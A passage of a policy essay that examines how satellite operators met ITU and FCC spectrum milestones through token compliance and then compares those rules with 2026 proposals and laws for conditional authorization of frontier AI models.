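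Part 100 partly fixes this by writing the leniency into the rule, so that operators and their rivals know in advance that a late system will lose rank. Dunstan had proposed something similar, but he would have demoted only the undeployed satellites. The new rule does not cover Amazon's first constellation. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)*, a law firm's guide to the changes, explains that companies already licensed through a processing round keep their existing deadlines. The FCC also kept the extension test, so an operator that faces demotion in 2033 can still ask to be excused.

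## How operators met milestones without building the system

An operator about to miss a milestone can ask for more time, as Amazon did, or try to pass more cheaply through token compliance, which means meeting the milestone's wording without making the progress it was meant to show.

Meeting a milestone without building the system differs from fraud because the operator's report is true. If the rule requires one working satellite and the operator has one, it has complied, even if it has no plans for the other 999 in its system. An operator commits fraud when it reports a satellite that isn't there or that can't use the frequencies the operator claims. Amazon's case was an honest failure, since it tried to build the system, fell short and said so.

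Wong and Hovstad, the AsiaSat engineers who distinguished paper satellites from virtual ones, also described "gap filler" satellites. These are working spacecraft that an operator moves into a slot they were not built for. The practice follows the Radio Regulations, but the engineers noted that it "may or may not be in line with the intent". A gap filler can start a service early or replace a satellite lost at launch. It can also sit in the slot for three months, serving nobody, to keep a filing alive. A regulator can't tell these uses apart until the gap filler leaves and either a permanent satellite arrives or the slot stays empty.

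### One satellite for thousands

The ITU's rule that one satellite secures spectrum rights for a whole constellation began as a practice of its Radiocommunication Bureau. CITEL's *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2019), a submission from the governments of the Americas, explains that the 2012 and 2015 conferences left constellations out when they defined "bringing into use". The Bureau filled the gap by accepting one satellite on one notified orbital plane, whatever the size of the system.

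The United Kingdom proposed a rule to the 2015 conference that would have required a minimum number of satellites, taken from the operator's own coordination request (ITU, 2015). The conference did not adopt it. In 2019 governments wrote the one-satellite test into the treaty and added the later milestones to limit its effects. The CITEL draft acknowledged that mismatches between the Register and the satellites in orbit had so far "not significantly impinged" on the efficient use of spectrum. The milestones were therefore largely a precaution against the very large filings then arriving.

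The test let Liechtenstein's 3ECOM filings keep their claim to all 288 satellites for five years after the 2021 deadline, with one satellite in each filing and an excuse at the 10 per cent stage. If each filing still has only one, missing the 50 per cent stage cuts it to two, unless the Board grants Open Cosmos its extra year. The ITU's April 2025 table also lists a French filing, AST-NG-NC-QV, with one satellite out of 5,538. It needed 553 by that August to avoid a cut. If it still had only one, it would keep a claim to ten.

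An operator that reports one satellite may have built many more. The ITU's *Special Section No. RES35/23* (2025) lists one satellite, Starlink-1255, against an American filing for 1,584. The ITU's *Special Section No. RES35/25* (2025) lists Starlink-3049 against another American filing for 1,512. SpaceX had thousands of satellites in orbit when these reports reached the ITU in July 2024, but one per filing was enough to pass. The reports look the same whether the operator has a fleet or a prototype, so rivals have to find out from other sources which it has.

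The holder of a filing does not have to own the one satellite it uses to bring the filing into use. Thales Alenia Space, a European satellite manufacturer, told the French frequency agency that it would bring a filing called MCSAT-2 LEO-2 into use with a satellite that another company operated. Thales said it would require the operator by contract to comply with its requests about controlling the satellite's transmissions.

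### One satellite for several slots

A geostationary operator needs only one satellite per slot, so it can cheaply keep several filings by moving one satellite between them. The ITU's *Report by the Radio Regulations Board to WRC-15* (2015) explains how the rules came to allow this. Before 2012, the treaty referred to "regular operation" without clearly defining it. When some governments claimed slots where a new satellite had spent about a week in testing before moving elsewhere, the Board rejected the claims.

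The 2012 conference replaced the vague phrase with the 90-day rule. The standard was now clear, but operators also knew exactly how long a satellite had to stay in a slot. The rules also let a government suspend a recorded claim for up to three years. An operator could park a satellite in a slot for 90 days, have its government declare the frequencies in use and then suspend them, and move the satellite to the next slot. If each move takes a month, one satellite with enough fuel could in theory hold claims to nine slots indefinitely, returning to each before its three-year suspension ran out.

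Before the conference ended, delegates recorded that such use "was not the intent of these new provisions" and called for a study. They asked the Bureau to find out where any relocated satellite had last served this purpose, but warned against obstructing operators who move satellites for good reasons.

The 2015 conference made governments provide this information whenever they claim a slot. The current version of the rule, the ITU's *Resolution 40 (Rev.WRC-19)* (2019), requires them to say whether the same satellite brought a different slot into use within the previous three years. If it did, they must name the last such slot, the filings involved and the date the satellite left. If a government leaves this out, the Bureau asks for it and allows 30 days, then sends a reminder and allows another 15. Since 2018, the Bureau has treated the slot as not in use if the government still hasn't answered.

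The rule penalizes governments only for failing to disclose a satellite's move, so a government that discloses every move keeps all its slots. Each disclosure has to name only the most recent move, so a rival must piece together several disclosures to reconstruct a satellite's route. The ITU publishes the disclosures and was still updating the list in June 2024.

The rules on suspension are stricter. If a government reports a suspension more than six months after it began, the delay beyond six months is deducted from its three years. If it reports more than 21 months after the suspension began, it loses the claim. This stops an operator from leaving a slot empty and reporting the gap only when someone asks.

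The new duty made the trade in placeholder satellites easier to observe but left it legal. A month before the 2015 conference, Wong and Hovstad had spoken of a "thriving international market" in satellites near the end of their lives.

Governments hesitated to ban operators from keeping a claim alive by moving an old satellite into the slot, because a ban would also have stopped operators from sending an old satellite to replace one that had just failed. A ban would have stopped EchoStar, which in 2013 moved EchoStar 6, a satellite launched in 2000, to a slot at 96.2 degrees west that Bermuda had claimed. Spectrum Five, which hoped to use a nearby slot under a later Dutch filing, objected because the move would keep Bermuda's earlier claim alive. The FCC allowed the move. A federal appeals court dismissed Spectrum Five's challenge in 2014 because the company had not shown that a ruling against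 the FCC would change Bermuda's position at the ITU.

### One satellite for several filings

A satellite can also support more than one filing without moving. According to the Board's 2015 report, an ITU filing does not represent a particular satellite. Several satellites can bring different frequencies in one filing into use.

Counting the same satellites towards two filings often does no harm. The ITU table lists two American filings, HIBLEO-2FL and HIBLEO-2FL2, each for 66 satellites and each with 75 deployed. Both belong to Iridium, a satellite phone company that launched 75 satellites for its current network, so the same fleet almost certainly counts towards both. If those satellites use the frequencies in both filings, each claim describes a real system. Double counting is a problem when the filings describe separate constellations and the operator has built only one.

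Resolution 35 requires disclosure but does not forbid counting a satellite twice. Because the reports name each satellite, anyone can compare the lists. France's MCSAT LEO filing (ITU, *Special Section No. RES35/2 MOD-1*, 2023) and the United Kingdom's THEO filing (ITU, *Special Section No. RES35/19 MOD-1*, 2026) both appear to rely on OneWeb's fleet. Neither document names the operator, but both filings have 18 orbital planes at 1,200 km and the same inclination. Their satellites also carry numbers from one series and came from several of the same launches.

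France reported 77 satellites and the United Kingdom 88, in each case exactly the minimum. The first 21 satellites on the French list do not appear on the British one, which suggests that somebody divided the fleet between the filings instead of counting it twice. The operator did not have to spread the satellites evenly across the eighteen planes, and in each filing seven planes had none.

Dividing the fleet works at the 10 per cent stage but not at the next one:

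| Filing | Counted at the 10 per cent stage | Needed at the 50 per cent stage |
|---|---|---|
| L5 | 279 | 1,346 |
| MCSAT LEO | 77 | 387 |
| THEO | 88 | 441 |
| Total | 444 | 2,174 |

OneWeb has a little over 600 satellites. That is enough to satisfy either the MCSAT LEO or the THEO filing, but it could satisfy both without another launch only if it can count the same satellites twice. It cannot satisfy L5 either way. Permission to count twice therefore matters much more at the later stage, and rivals should compare the lists again then.

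The THEO report also shows that the ITU's practice of counting each frequency band separately worked as a check. THEO covered twelve bands. In eight of them, the United Kingdom reported 88 satellites. In the other four it had only one, SL0013, and the ITU marked the milestone as missed. If the ITU had counted the whole fleet together, that one satellite could have held the four bands for all 882 satellites.

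### Filing again

Each ITU filing has its own deadline, and an operator can file again for the same orbit before its old claim expires. The new filing has priority only from its own date, so anyone who filed in between moves ahead.

The loss of priority deters refiling only when another operator has filed for the same slot. If an operator claimed a geostationary slot in 2026 and refiled just before the first filing expired in 2033, a rival that had filed in 2028 would gain priority. If nobody else had filed, the operator could hold the slot until 2040 without a satellite. Two coordination requests of ordinary size would cost it less than 70,000 francs before the surcharge.

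An operator can get a similar result by making several filings early. The United Kingdom has two filings for 882 satellites each, THEO and VERA, with seven-year deadlines about eight months apart. THEO describes nearly the same orbits as MCSAT LEO and overlaps with it in several bands. MCSAT LEO reached its 50 per cent deadline in January 2026, but THEO's does not fall until June 2028 and VERA's until March 2029. If the earliest filing is cut back, an operator with access to the later ones can still use those, though at a lower rank. The seven-year deadlines imply that the British filings date from 2016 and 2017, before the ITU adopted its milestones, so nobody designed the filings to get around Resolution 35, but they still weaken it.

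Milestones can also push governments to remove duplicate filings. The ITU's *Special Section No. RES35/21 SUP* (2026) records that in November 2025 the United States asked the ITU to suppress the milestone entry for USASAT-NGSO-3A-R. The filing was listed with one satellite out of 1,584 and was due to reach the 10 per cent stage six weeks later. SpaceX, which uses a sister filing to USASAT-NGSO-3A-R, had more than enough satellites in orbit to pass. It probably decided that the claim was not worth keeping when it had others, such as Norway's STEAM-2B. The ITU's *Special Section RES35/22 MOD-1* shows that STEAM-2B, which had the same size and deadline, passed with one satellite to spare.

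### Asking for too many

When a company with an inflated filing misses an ITU milestone, it loses only satellites it never expected to build. This weakens the deterrent that percentage milestones should create by setting larger targets for larger filings.

E-Space has two of the largest filings, one through France and one through Rwanda. De Selding reports in *E-Space registers 116,640-satellite C-band network with ITU through France* that the French system would have 810 orbital planes, which works out at 144 satellites in each. After he reported that the Rwandan network had been scaled back, the company said it remained committed to that filing. If the Rwandan filing keeps its original size, one satellite by September 2028 would preserve the claim to all 337,320 for another two years. By September 2030, E-Space would need 33,732 satellites, more than three times as many as SpaceX had in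 orbit in January 2026.

The FCC's new penalty lowers the rank of the whole system, which should discourage inflated requests more than a cut does. But no system licensed under this penalty will reach the halfway test before 2033.

### Splitting a system

A rule that starts at a certain size gives operators a reason to stay just below it. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that, outside processing rounds, only constellations of 200 or more satellites should have to post a bond. Amazon warned that operators would divide large systems into smaller ones to avoid the bond. The FCC agreed and dropped the threshold in its July 2026 order.

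Amazon calculated that the original proposal would require a $135 million bond for 15,000 satellites. Outside a processing round, an operator could have avoided the bond by splitting the same system into 76 applications for no more than 199 satellites each.

Under the final rule, an operator that wants priority must post a bond, regardless of the size of its system. An operator that split its system into five applications and wanted priority for each would have to post five $10 million bonds, so it now has a reason to keep the system together. The rule looks sound, but it was a response to predicted behavior, and no operator has yet tested it. The FCC used similar reasoning when it started the milestone clock at the conditional grant, so that operators no longer benefited from leaving paperwork unfinished.

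### Contracts that commit nobody

In early FCC schedules, like Spectrum Five's, the first interim milestone was a construction contract. But a contract is easy to sign if the buyer can postpone the work or cancel cheaply.

The FCC responded by requiring a binding contract without such loopholes. Its staff then had to read each contract and decide whether it committed the company to build on time. The FCC could catch weak commitments this way, and Globalstar lost its dispute partly over the terms of its contract. But the FCC had to argue over the documents in each case, and it later reversed its decision on NetSat 28.

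In 2015 the FCC dropped these interim milestones and relied on the rising bond and the launch deadlines. A constellation operator no longer gains anything by signing an empty contract, but the FCC also lost its way of checking progress during the first six years. The June 2026 order on Amazon again relied on evidence from contracts and added a right to inspect the satellites.

### Networks built to save a licence

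Mobile carriers have more room for token compliance because they can build a network that is of little use to anyone. Some American licences required only "substantial service", the standard in FiberTower's case, so the FCC had to decide afterwards whether a holder had done enough.

Dish, now part of EchoStar, planned to meet a March 2020 deadline with a narrowband network for connecting devices such as meters and sensors. Its licences let it choose the technology, so it could reasonably argue that this complied. But the spectrum could also have carried mobile broadband, and in 2018 the FCC questioned the plan. The FCC later replaced the milestone with one that specified the service it wanted, and Dish promised a 5G network covering 70 per cent of the population by June 2023, with payments of up to $2.2 billion if it fell short.

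The Straight Path case shows how token compliance can turn into false reporting. The company held nearly a thousand licences for high-frequency wireless links. In 2015 an anonymous report accused it of renewing them by citing equipment that it had installed only briefly or not at all. The FCC investigated and concluded that Straight Path had not deployed service as its licences required. In a January 2017 settlement, the company agreed to pay $15 million, surrender 196 licences, and sell the rest, with a fifth of the proceeds going to the Treasury.

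Verizon bought Straight Path for about $3.1 billion the following year. Straight Path's shareholders profited greatly from licences the company had barely used, even after the FCC had disproved its claims. The settlement did move the spectrum to a carrier with the money to use it.

### What the ITU can check

The ITU has no inspectors, and governments supply the data for milestone reports. Under No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations, the Bureau can ask a government to explain when reliable information suggests that its claim is false. The government has three months to answer. If it doesn't, the Bureau sends two reminders, each allowing another month, and can then ask the Board to cancel the entry. Other countries must still take the entry into account until the Board decides, so a government that says nothing gains at least five months.

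According to the Board's 2015 report, information from satellite-tracking databases, operators' websites, private monitoring or the press can justify an inquiry but not settle it. The Board normally treats the government's answer as reliable, but notes that this does not mean the answer has been validated. The Bureau can ask which satellite is involved and whether it can actually use the frequencies, and an answer that doesn't demonstrate this is treated as no answer.

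Two other limits help a government that has something to hide. The Board considers only documents it can publish, so it returns confidential evidence even if that evidence could settle the case. A government can also make the Bureau drop an inquiry by invoking Article 48 of the ITU's constitution, which leaves countries free to run military radio as they choose. In 2015 the Bureau was even accepting vague replies about "strategic governmental purposes", and the Board asked that year's conference whether governments should have to cite the article explicitly. Wong and Hovstad listed misuse of Article 48 among the threats to the ITU's authority.

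The Board also focuses on whether a claim is in use now and avoids reopening its history, which is practical because evidence from decades ago is hard to find. But a government that made a false claim can keep its early date if a real satellite arrives before anyone objects. Wong and Hovstad complained that networks falsely entered before 2012 had stayed in the Register.

In the clearest case of a claim being disproved at the ITU, the Bureau only corrected the date on which Germany's COURIER-3 went out of service. China lost BLMIT-1 because it did not answer, which is weaker evidence that its original claim was false.

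### Rivals as inspectors

Competitors often know more about a suspicious satellite than the Bureau does, and they have a reason to report it. In 2015 the Board reported that governments were challenging each other's claims more often. Typically, a newcomer had failed to reach a coordination agreement with the holder of an unused claim nearby. Some newcomers tried to get the claim cancelled instead of continuing to negotiate.

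A newcomer that challenges a rival's claim out of self-interest may still be right. If the slot is empty, cancelling the claim does what the rules intend. But a challenge can also pressure an operator that has a real satellite and untidy paperwork, because the operator has to defend itself while the newcomer risks little. By 2019 the rules required the Bureau to give its reason for each query, so the holder at least knows what it has to answer.

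Companies in American proceedings have the same mixture of motives. SpaceX asked the FCC to limit the late satellites of Amazon, a competitor. It also accused EchoStar of leaving spectrum idle, and later bought some of EchoStar's licences. The FCC could use SpaceX's evidence in both cases, but it had to judge separately whether the remedy SpaceX wanted would benefit anyone else.

### What makes a milestone expensive to fake

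The milestones that operators met most easily required a single event, such as signing a contract or keeping one satellite in place for 90 days. A larger claim did not require more work. Afterward, the operator could stop building or move the satellite elsewhere and still keep the claim for years.

The ITU's later milestones are harder to fake because they require operators to deploy a share of the whole constellation. Even operators that met only the minimum had to name dozens or hundreds of real satellites whose launches outsiders could look up. Counting by band made faking harder still, as THEO's single satellite in four bands showed. Operators must also keep a completed constellation close to full size, which should prevent them from assembling a fleet for one inspection, though few systems have reached that stage.

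Requiring expensive hardware does not by itself prevent operators from faking a milestone. A communications satellite may cost more than a hundred million dollars, but an operator that already has an old one pays only for the fuel and control staff to move it. SpaceX could name 159 satellites for a Norwegian filing because it had launched thousands for its own network. A milestone is expensive to fake only if the holder must do new work to pass it, and large companies have the most existing work to reuse.

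## Conditional authorization of frontier AI in law and in proposals

As of December 2026, no government makes permission to train or release a frontier model depend on meeting milestones by set dates. Some can order a developer to withdraw a model, and several require reports. Commentators call many of these arrangements licensing, but they do not require the developer to get permission first, so there is no permission that could lapse.

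The term "conditional authorization" covers five kinds of rule. Under a duty to notify, a developer tells the government that it has, for example, trained a very large model, and carries on without waiting for an answer. If the rule requires permission before training, the developer can't start the training run until an official agrees. If it requires permission before release, the developer can build a model and use it internally, but can't offer it to customers until an official agrees. Permission with continuing conditions, which is conditional authorization in the full sense, can end after release if the developer stops meeting the terms. A power to suspend lets a government stop a model whose developer never needed permission.

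| Kind of rule | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Yes, in the European Union; California requires reports of safety incidents |
| Permission before training | No |
| Permission before release | In China, for many services open to the public; disputed in the United States |
| Permission with continuing conditions | Not for frontier models as such; the EU imposes continuing duties without granting a permission |
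| Power to suspend | Yes, in the EU; the United States has used export controls for this |

Chinese rules dating from August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, the authorities treat registration as approval. They focus on political content, and a company can train a model or use it internally without their permission.

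### The voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

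The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing unreleased models. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Because these partners get access only after the government's review period, the public may wait considerably longer than a month.

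According to the accounting firm EY, the administration had already announced on 5 May that several leading developers would voluntarily give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release.

The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). After officials met the companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the White House planned to exempt open models. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so a review after release would come too late to contain it. The secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan, because they have to ask the government whether a model is over the threshold, while a satellite operator can work out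 years ahead that it needs 158 satellites by a certain day.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is what happened in June. On the 12th, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic, and the public lost access to both. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had planned a general launch of its GPT-5.6 model, but on the 26th it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a general launch.

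The centre argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that officials now set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when everyone else gets it. It also objects that a president could use a secret standard to favour one company over another. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a similar view from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University. She calls the review a system of soft compliance and thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

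The reply rests on the text of the order, since Section 3 rules out reading it as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order encourages early access without requiring it. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), takes a middle position, calling the order voluntary in form but pointing out that the classified benchmarks and the review window are substantial institutions, which a later government could put to other uses.

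The reply is right about the order, but the government did not need the order to take Anthropic's models away from the public. It used export controls, which it could apply just as easily to a company that had joined the review. By July the United States therefore had voluntary notification backed by an improvised power to suspend. This arrangement can influence a developer as much as a licence would, but it gives the developer no published conditions to meet. The centre also claims that OpenAI agreed to a limited launch because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but the main evidence is that the two events were two weeks apart.

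Nothing in the order lapses or tightens on a milestone. The only time limit on reviewing a model, the 30 days, restrains the government.

In September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. Six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a two-page accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. The companies need no permission for their models, so none could be withdrawn if a company ignored an auditor's findings.

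### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers do not need permission to train or release a general-purpose model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. From then on, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

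Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. Under Article 93 it can also order the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can therefore lose the European market by neglecting a continuing duty, which comes close to conditional authorization. But the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts, whereas an American satellite licence ends automatically if the operator has nothing in orbit at its first deadline. The European approach is safer for a developer with a good explanation, though it depends on officials who have enough staff and are willing to act against a large company.

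The Act gives developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the accompanying code of practice, which many of the leading developers signed in 2025, signatories normally update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A late report can lead to an inquiry or a fine, but it doesn't automatically restrict what the developer may do.

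### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and review it every year. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger.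 It must also send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and can change them as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Satellite operators also choose the constellation size against which regulators will judge them. However, an operator that later reduces its filing loses part of its claim, while a developer that weakens its framework loses only some credibility.

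Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After late amendments, the act follows the Californian model. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states set reporting deadlines, some of them recurring, but a developer that misses one pays a penalty and can still train and release models. A $1 million penalty matters about as little to the largest companies as a forfeited bond did to Amazon.

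### Companies' own if-then commitments

The frameworks that California requires companies to publish grew out of if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company promises that if a model has that capability, it will apply stronger safeguards before going further.

Anthropic adopted the first such policy in 2023. OpenAI's version, rewritten in April 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. Google DeepMind also ties its security and release precautions to named capability levels.

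These commitments become stricter when a model reaches a measured threshold, so they are closer to a milestone than anything in the executive order. But the trigger is a capability rather than a date, so the stronger safeguards can wait three years if a model takes that long to reach the threshold. The company also designs the test, runs it and decides whether the model has reached the threshold, whereas a satellite operator doesn't judge whether it has met its own milestones.

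The company can also revise the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a commitment to hold back its models until it had adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. It replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, though some have target dates. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, with no external standard to stop them. The paper gives no details of the individual cases.

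Companies sometimes set stricter limits on themselves. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to do research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that the company also postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic is free to shorten both delays at any time.

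### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

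Under the outline, a company would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

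This is mandatory testing combined with a power to suspend. A developer whose model passed, or whose test results drew no objection, would not need a licence to continue. Stanton mentions no deadline for the developer to prove itself again.

Amodei also proposes limiting how fast AI can improve AI by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. This is the only part of the plan with a fixed length of time, and it would set the earliest point at which a developer may act, whereas a satellite milestone is a deadline.

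The wait would also end automatically after 60 to 90 days, without the developer having to produce any particular evidence. In this respect it resembles the ten-year limit on priority in an FCC processing round. Testers could use the wait to look for problems, and the government could then block the model.

Under an earlier Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. To apply these thresholds, a regulator would have to estimate harm that has not happened yet, which is far harder than counting satellites in orbit.

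David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building. The FCC's flat bond is likewise harder on small constellations.

Sacks is right about fixed costs in general, but his objection is weaker against this plan because Amodei proposes rules for frontier models, and most custom business models are far below the frontier. The objection would become serious if a law counted every modified version of a frontier model as a new one. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption broad enough to satisfy Sacks might also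 exempt those models.

### Other plans for federal law

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This is close to a safety milestone, in which a developer delivers evidence before taking a further step. The education technologist Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair until someone sets the thresholds and names an authority to judge the evidence. With both in place, the proposal would go further than any rule now in force.

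ARI's six minimum conditions address who holds authority. Developers could advise on safety standards, but a government agency would set them and penalize violations. Frontier models would have to pass an evaluation before release, and evaluation would continue afterwards. A defined procedure would let the government prohibit, restrict or pause a model that broke the standards or posed a substantial risk. Independent auditors would verify compliance, but the government would do this itself until a reliable private market existed. Federal law would displace state laws only narrowly, and only if it met the other five conditions.

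Conditional authorization consists mainly of continuing evaluation and a power to restrict. ARI's conditions don't specify how often evaluation should happen or what follows if a developer fails to submit one. A satellite licence sets both the schedule and the consequence of missing it. ARI also says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, but the EU does require developers to mitigate systemic risks.

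The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. A temporary restriction reverses the usual milestone logic, because the government's order would lapse unless officials renewed or justified it.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators had been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. OpenAI favours replacing state laws with a national standard. Anthropic opposes that unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google has suggested an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits. None of these plans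 had become law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### What a licence would attach to

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), a Lawfare article by a RAND Corporation analyst, is the oldest of these proposals and discusses licence design most fully. It divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the computer hardware, training the model and deploying it. Regulators could license each stage separately. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

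Alternatively, a developer could get a single licence before training and have to meet requirements throughout training and deployment to keep it. A third design requires a licence only for deployment, but makes it depend on how the developer trained the model. Smith warns that rules covering only deployment could miss dangers that arise earlier. For example, a foreign government might steal a model from a poorly protected data centre before the developer applies to release it.

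The licence conditions would include information security, evaluations at regular intervals during training, further tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. This is the closest of the published designs to a satellite licence, because the holder must keep meeting conditions to retain it. But the article sets no dates or schedule of penalties. It also concedes that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy in January 2024 and that the government lacked expertise. Both are reasons to be cautious about making a licence depend on a test result.

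In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, instead of every model above a computing threshold. Training methods change quickly, so a threshold may soon capture the wrong models. Many of the risks also come from what a company does before it releases a product, such as how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally.

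A spending threshold would address much of Sacks's complaint, since it exempts small companies regardless of what they build. It would also be harder to avoid by splitting a project into smaller models, a tactic similar to the one Amazon expected satellite operators to use to avoid the FCC's 200-satellite threshold. But it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger rival's work. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose a permission that lapses. If a regulator added one, it would have to decide whether a company that fails on one model should lose its right to develop all the others.

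Other writers have looked to drug regulation, where a manufacturer must run trials and win approval before it can sell. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the US Food and Drug Administration, found that the comparison fits badly in several places. A drug is the same compound in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a model is hard to define as a product because developers keep training it and customers connect it to other software. Trials work when researchers know roughly which harms to look for, and nobody can list the harms of frontier AI with confidence, let alone estimate their probability. The harm can also spread to people who never used the product. Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying a model, so it is unclear which of them should apply for approval.

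Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval rules would be a poor fit for frontier AI if governments applied them simplistically, but they don't rule them out. They expect better testing methods and experience with lighter rules to remove some of the obstacles. Their argument is strongest against relying on a single decision before release. Drug regulators also use accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it completes further trials. This is closer to a milestone rule than ordinary approval is.

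No one appears to have worked out the comparison with satellite and spectrum milestones in detail. The proposals draw on audits, product testing and drug approval, which assess whether something is safe enough to go ahead. Spectrum regulators also check whether a license holder has done what it promised by the promised date. AI law has almost no such checks, apart from reporting deadlines and Anthropic's non-binding roadmap.

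## What AI milestones could look like, and how they could be gamed

A milestone for a frontier developer could concern either deployment or safety. A deployment milestone requires the developer to build or use something by a set date, just as the FCC requires half of a satellite constellation to be working by year six. A safety milestone requires the developer to provide evidence of safety, either by a set date or before it takes a further step.

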